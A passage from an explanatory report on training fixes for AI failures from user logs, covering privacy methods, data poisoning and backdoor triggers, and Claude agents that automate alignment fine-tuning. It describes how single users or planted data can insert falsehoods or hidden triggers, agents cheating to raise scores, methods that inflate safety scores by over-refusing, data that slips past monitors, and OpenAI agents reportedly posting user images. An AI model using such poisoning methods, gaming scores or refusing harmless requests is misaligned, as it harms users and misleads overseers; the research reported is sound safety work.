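OpenAI also trains its models not to repeat training data and to refuse requests for private information. This training patches the model's behaviour, but the memorised text may still be in its weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style, and it then emitted training text 150 times as often as in normal use.

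### Hiding the person and keeping the failure

Developers can reduce the risk before training, but each method removes some information that a patch might need.

| Method | What it protects | What the patch may lose |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Names, numbers and the link to an account | Very little, but a distinctive story can still identify someone |
| Aggregation | Individual conversations, if the groups are large | Exact wording, and failures seen only once or twice |
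| Synthetic replacement | Most personal details, if the new text doesn't copy them | Details that caused the failure without anyone noticing |
| Differentially private training | Each person's data, up to a provable limit | Some accuracy, and anything that only a few logs could teach |

De-identification is the easiest safeguard to apply and the weakest. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found identifying details in 48% of the WildChat translation requests they examined, where people paste whole letters and documents. Removing such details would still have left accounts of drug use and sexual preferences.

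A leak in 2026 shows a similar gap. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took images people had put into ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites, in 53 known instances. The images had passed through a filter meant to break the link to their owners, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). OpenAI has not said what the images showed, but removing the account name does little to protect someone whose face is in a photograph. The two articles describe consent differently, one saying that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data and the other that they had not opted out.

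Aggregation, the method behind Clio, is more useful for finding failures than for training, because a summary of 500 complaints contains no user prompts to train on.

In synthetic replacement, a model or a person writes new conversations that contain the same failure. The lift notice could become a notice about a school closing its car park, as long as the request still has a word limit and a pair of dates to copy. But rewriting can remove the cause of the failure. If the chatbot misread the dates because the engineer's note was a badly pasted table, a tidy new note won't reproduce the error. Developers can check for this by running the unpatched model on the new requests and keeping those on which it still fails.

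Differential privacy is the only method of the four with a mathematical guarantee. Let A be any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private if, for any one person's data,

P(result in A with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in A without it) + δ

Here δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to every step. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) used ε = 6.7 and lost little accuracy. Their larger model scored 87.8% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 90.2% without privacy. But ε = 6.7 is a loose limit, since it allows one person's data to make a result up to about 800 times as likely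 (e^6.7). Carlini and colleagues found that even very loose guarantees stopped them from extracting planted strings, so protection in practice can be much stronger than the formula guarantees.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) combined the last two methods in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They used differential privacy to train a generator on real user requests, generated synthetic requests with it, and filtered these to match the mix of real requests. Models fine-tuned on the synthetic requests did about as well as those fine-tuned on the real ones.

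For common failures, then, developers lose little by training on replacements. Rare failures are harder, because a guarantee that limits the influence of any one person's data also limits what the model learns from a failure only one person reported. For these, a reviewer can read the log, with the user's permission, and write new examples of the same failure. Anthropic's patch for relationship guidance worked in much the same way.

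### Users who rate in bad faith

Privacy methods assume that the user is honest. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with access only to prompts and rating buttons can change a model's answers to other users. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then rates that statement highly. After preference training on those ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood when other people asked ordinary questions. The researchers used this attack to insert invented facts and fake financial news, and to make the model write code with security flaws.

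Such ratings are harder to spot than praise for complying with improper requests. A made-up fact about a company contains nothing offensive for a filter to catch, so the developer would have to check whether it is true.

Judging users by their whole record instead of by single ratings can help filter out malicious feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of training a chatbot on feedback from a mix of helpful people and trolls. Methods that considered each user's whole record worked best, since trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But this conflicts with privacy. Anthropic removes the user's identity from feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations, so any check on a user's record would have to happen before the identity is removed. Such a check would also do little against someone who spreads ratings over many accounts.

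Differential privacy protects honest users and also limits how much a bad-faith user can influence the model, but this limit weakens quickly when bad-faith users cooperate. If each account can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, ten accounts can change it by a factor of up to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether a large amount of clean data protects a model from poisoned data. In one experiment with RLHF, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request. (A backdoor is a hidden behaviour with a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*.) In another experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set.

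### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues' own experiments are more worrying, because adding clean data made the poison work. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. After fine-tuning on the combined data, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

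They found the same pattern with other kinds of data. In the table, each rate is for prompts or images that contain the trigger.

| Behaviour after training | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen writes like someone from the 19th century, after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen gives misaligned answers, after learning to exploit scoring rules | 6.7% | 15.7% |
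| A small image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row concerns inoculation prompting. The poisoned examples had a system prompt asking the model to exploit the scoring rules, and the clean ones had a normal prompt. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the first prompt, so a developer who tested the poisoned examples alone would have seen almost no harm. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed near that of the untrained model even after the clean data was added. These figures are each run's highest during training, so they may overstate the final effect.

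Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Qwen gave no German answers when the researchers trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and at most 4.0% of its answers were German when they used twenty times as many poisoned lists.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change. This has no visible effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple statistical model, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears is

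L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With q = 1, the formula gives:

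| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

The last row fits another finding, that poisoning requires a minimum amount of poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned ones. But the formula can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

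The clean examples work like the contrast pairs in a good corrective dataset. A developer who combines poisoned logs with carefully matched retention data could therefore teach the model a backdoor more effectively than one who uses the logs alone.

Some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments show what might help, though they did not test a complete defence. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions stopped the German answers. Replacing half of them only reduced the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the responses to the instructions. In the experiment on scoring rules, even general instructions raised misaligned answers somewhat, to 9.7%. Inspecting the examples is also unreliable, because a reviewer would see nothing objectionable in a list of numbers.

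Removing the trigger worked best, and German answers fell to zero in all nine versions of the experiment when the researchers deleted the names from every example. They suggest that developers remove or standardise anything that identifies where data came from, such as a template used by only one source, before mixing datasets. For a patch built from logs, this would mean putting real conversations, synthetic scenarios and retention data into the same format. They have not tested this on data with an unknown trigger, and an attacker can choose a trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as a first name. Their models were also small, and they built the poisoned data themselves, so nobody knows how often the effect occurs by accident. A developer can at least run the safety tests on a model trained on the full mixture, under each system prompt that appears in the training data, instead of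 approving each dataset separately.

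## Can AI systems build the patches themselves?

Language models already write many of the examples in corrective datasets, but people usually choose the training method, read the test results and decide what to try next. In 2026, researchers began giving these steps to AI agents. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human intervention. In a broader study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents work on ten types of failure.

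### Ten failures and a 30-minute budget

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve.

| Failure type | What the model does wrong | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with a user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
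| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States falsehoods under pressure despite knowing better | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
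| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealed uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate program scored the patched model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read before their next attempt.

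The agents could use almost any training method and build their own data, but they could not write the answers themselves, take them from a stronger model or use any benchmark questions. Another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules. Without the rules, an agent could have succeeded by training the small model to imitate Claude.

### Why one neglected benchmark ruins the score

Every failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each of them, the researchers calculated

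share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

Suppose one patch closes 60% of the gap on all three benchmarks, and another closes 90%, 89% and 1%. The ordinary average is 60% for both. The geometric mean is also 60% for the first patch, but for the second it is

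(0.90 × 0.89 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.20

or 20%. If the third benchmark had not improved at all, the second patch would have scored zero.

This strictness matters because a patch can exploit the quirks of one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods barely changed the average score on the other benchmarks. Some of the agents' methods also scored well just by refusing more. On one of those benchmarks, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

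### Results on new tests

In the main experiment, the agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

For each failure, the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents, which tested the same underlying behaviour in different material. The hidden test for prompt injection, for instance, had the model use tools. The top method on the leaderboard beat the unpatched model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

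For each failure, the researchers then picked whichever leading method had the best held-out score and tested it with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a situation and converses with the model being tested, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The patched models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked when the researchers used them to retrain larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

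But methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard did not always produce better behaviour in conversation. On deception, the unpatched model had a Petri score of 7.5 (lower is better). A method near the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4, the winner reduced it to 5.7, and a method near the bottom raised it to 8.1. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. These comparisons cover only four methods for each of two failures, but they suggest that the later hours of the search added little.

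The check on general ability was weak. The agents' patches had to pass tests of knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, each with 200 to 300 questions. The researchers rejected a patch only if its confidence interval on one of the tests fell entirely below the original model's, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. All ten of the reported patches lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The patch for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by ten points. Anthropic says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", but the tests could rule out only large losses.

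### What the agents proposed

The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on Wei and colleagues' synthetic data. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, usually DPO. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it gave better results.

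The agents also rediscovered, or read about, much of the standard advice on corrective datasets. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 63% included retention data or a penalty for moving away from the original model, and 55% used contrast pairs. In one run, the best method for reducing deception used contrast pairs. The agent put a statement, for example about the capital of Australia, in a passage for the model to continue. In one version the statement was false and the desired response corrected it, while in the other it was true and the desired response continued the passage. The agent also added examples in which the model had to follow formatting instructions, so that it wouldn't start ignoring legitimate requests. This method used between 2,000 and 2,600 examples and closed 82% of the gap.

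The typical dataset ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, but within most failure types, the higher-scoring methods used no more data than the lower-scoring ones. Power seeking was the clear exception, with an average of 286 examples in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods and 530 in the highest. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that enlarging a particular dataset would be useless.

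The choice of loss seemed to matter much more. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a sycophancy patch three times, restricting what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with existing public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, with any data | 18.7% |
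| Any method and any data | 26.4% |

The self-distillation in the third row adds a loss term that pulls the model's probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself. The copy's prompt can, for example, contain the question without the user's pressure. The unrestricted winner also shifted the copy's activations away from sycophancy, which made it a better teacher.

The scoring rule exaggerates the differences. With supervised fine-tuning and their own data, the agents closed 37.0% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback but only 1.1% on one about social sycophancy, and the second figure greatly lowered their overall score. The unrestricted winner closed 67.7% and 33.3%, respectively. Each row also comes from a single search, and the researchers did not run the held-out tests on these patches. Even so, the result suggests that developers who only rewrite their examples may miss improvements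 they could get by changing how they train on them.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the failures. All 28 had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, which Chen's team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

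However, the people could not revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. This is a severe handicap under a geometric mean, because an idea that misses one benchmark scores zero and its author never learns which benchmark it missed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

The agents also had about 150 attempts per failure, and reporting the best of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

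One of Anthropic's headline comparisons is even more lopsided. It compares the 85% of the deception gap that agents closed, averaged over several runs, with the 20% that the average human idea closed. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is more relevant to a developer who would pick the most promising idea.

The researchers interpret the results as a case for dividing the work, with agents searching through many methods and people refining the best ones. Cost supports this division, since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the GPUs, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour. But starting from a human proposal did not help much, as agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Both groups had the same survey of earlier research, so neither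 worked entirely without human ideas.

### Larger models and the pull of over-refusal

A patch for one failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. This time they used Petri for scoring and a somewhat different list, which included self-harm, harassment and emotional reliance. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B. The score was

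(number of behaviours improved / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed on those behaviours

A patch that closed half the gap on one behaviour and did nothing for the rest would score 0.1 × 50%, or 5%.

The behaviours conflicted with each other less than the researchers had feared. On the 72-billion-parameter model, 141 of 227 submissions improved all ten behaviours. Improving them did conflict with helpfulness. The best accepted patch for GLM-4-32B scored 21.6%, while another submission scored 48.0% but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions for that model, 69 failed this over-refusal check. The two winning patches only just passed it, so without that limit, the search would have produced much higher safety scores and a less useful model.

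### Sonnet 5 patches an early Opus 4.8

The study's last experiment is closer to what an AI company might do. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 patch an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (they score 156 and 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI). The checkpoint had already had some supervised training with data relevant to alignment, but not most of the training that Anthropic uses to make a model behave well.

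Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure is hard to interpret because production training also has to cover behaviour outside the ten failures, which the trial did not measure. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 results on the same kind of audit used to guide the search, so it is not a held-out score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could weaken or undo it.

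An earlier study gives reason for caution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Claude agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But The Decoder reported that the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

### From production logs to a patch

All of these agents began with a failure that somebody had already defined. Pioneer Agent, from the company Fastino Labs, starts from the logs of a deployed model. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, built it for small models that do one narrow job, such as sorting customers' requests by intent or finding names in a document. It receives logged outputs that a person or a model has marked as wrong, and then works through five steps:

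1. It sorts the errors into types and tests the model on new inputs to confirm each weakness.
2. It builds a dataset with target proportions of 40% to 60% correct examples, including corrected failures, 25% to 35% similar inputs with a different right answer, and 10% to 20% of the model's earlier training data.
3. It retrains the model.
4. It tests the new model on the failures and on examples that the old model got right.
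5. It accepts the update only if the new model gets no more than two of those previously correct examples wrong. Otherwise it tries again.

Atreja and colleagues tested Pioneer Agent on seven sets of synthetic logs with increasing amounts of noise. It improved the model or maintained its performance on all seven, while naive retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points. In two simulated deployments, Pioneer Agent raised intent classification accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3% and the F1 score for finding names and similar items from 0.345 to 0.810.

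The researchers built both deployments from public benchmarks, so the logs were probably tidier than those of a real product. The tasks also have clear right answers, which makes failures much easier to identify than in conversations about relationships or health. The limit of two errors is stricter on a large test than on a small one. With 200 previously correct examples, two errors are still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. Since the agent can retrain until it passes, a developer needs a separate held-out test before release.

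### Finding what a model cannot do

A log or benchmark may show that a model gave a bad answer without showing which part of the task it got wrong. A wrong solution to a mathematical problem may come from the wrong equation, an arithmetic error or a missing unit, and each calls for different training examples. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed grading criteria to separate such causes.

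CRAFT started with 1,161 questions about finance and law and 20,443 criteria for judging the answers, such as whether the answer cites the relevant statute. A model turned each criterion into a short description of the skill it tests. CRAFT then grouped similar skills into a tree, using a procedure adapted from Clio, and calculated how often the target model passed the criteria in each branch. It selected weak branches, broad or narrow, that had more than 30 criteria each. A generator wrote 40 new prompts for each selected branch, and a teacher model answered them, giving a training set of about 1,000 examples.

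Gupta and colleagues compared this with two datasets of the same size, one generated from randomly chosen questions and the other using EvalTree, an earlier method that groups whole questions instead of criteria. The table gives the fine-tuned models' average scores on six finance and seven legal benchmarks that were not used in the diagnosis.

| Model and domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
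| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight cases, but several leads were small. Some individual results were poor. On questions about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7 after training on CRAFT's data and 21.8 after training on the random examples. Gupta and colleagues measured the variation between repeated answers from the same trained model, but not between training runs. They also compared only the three datasets with each other, so the results don't show how much any of them improved the original model.

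The approach should also work for failures of conduct if somebody writes the criteria. A rubric for personal advice could include separate criteria for whether the model noticed that it had heard only one side and whether it kept its view when the user objected.

### Choosing the failures and judging the tests

Agents can search for a patch only once they have a score to improve. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so an agent working from them would have had no reason to fix the model's flattery. New or very rare failures are the hardest to patch this way, because people have to notice and describe them first.

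They also have to decide what the tests should reward. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues manually inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the benchmark provoked the failure. This work matters because, in the experiments with single benchmarks, the agents improved results on the benchmark they were given and little else. Setting the limit on over-refusal is a similar decision, because no experiment can determine how many harmless requests a model should refuse in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

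Judging the results is hard to delegate because an agent under pressure to raise a score may cheat. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and the researchers reported none of those methods. But Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating and ran the Petri audits, so they may share blind spots that only a person or an unrelated model would notice. Reading the training data is not enough either. In a deliberate stress test, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data written by a model could pass a screening monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

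Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, because much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, so their success is weak evidence about failures for which no good test exists. Their agents could also try a new idea every half hour or so. A failure that appears only after a model has worked alone for several days would allow far fewer attempts, and people would have much longer transcripts to check.
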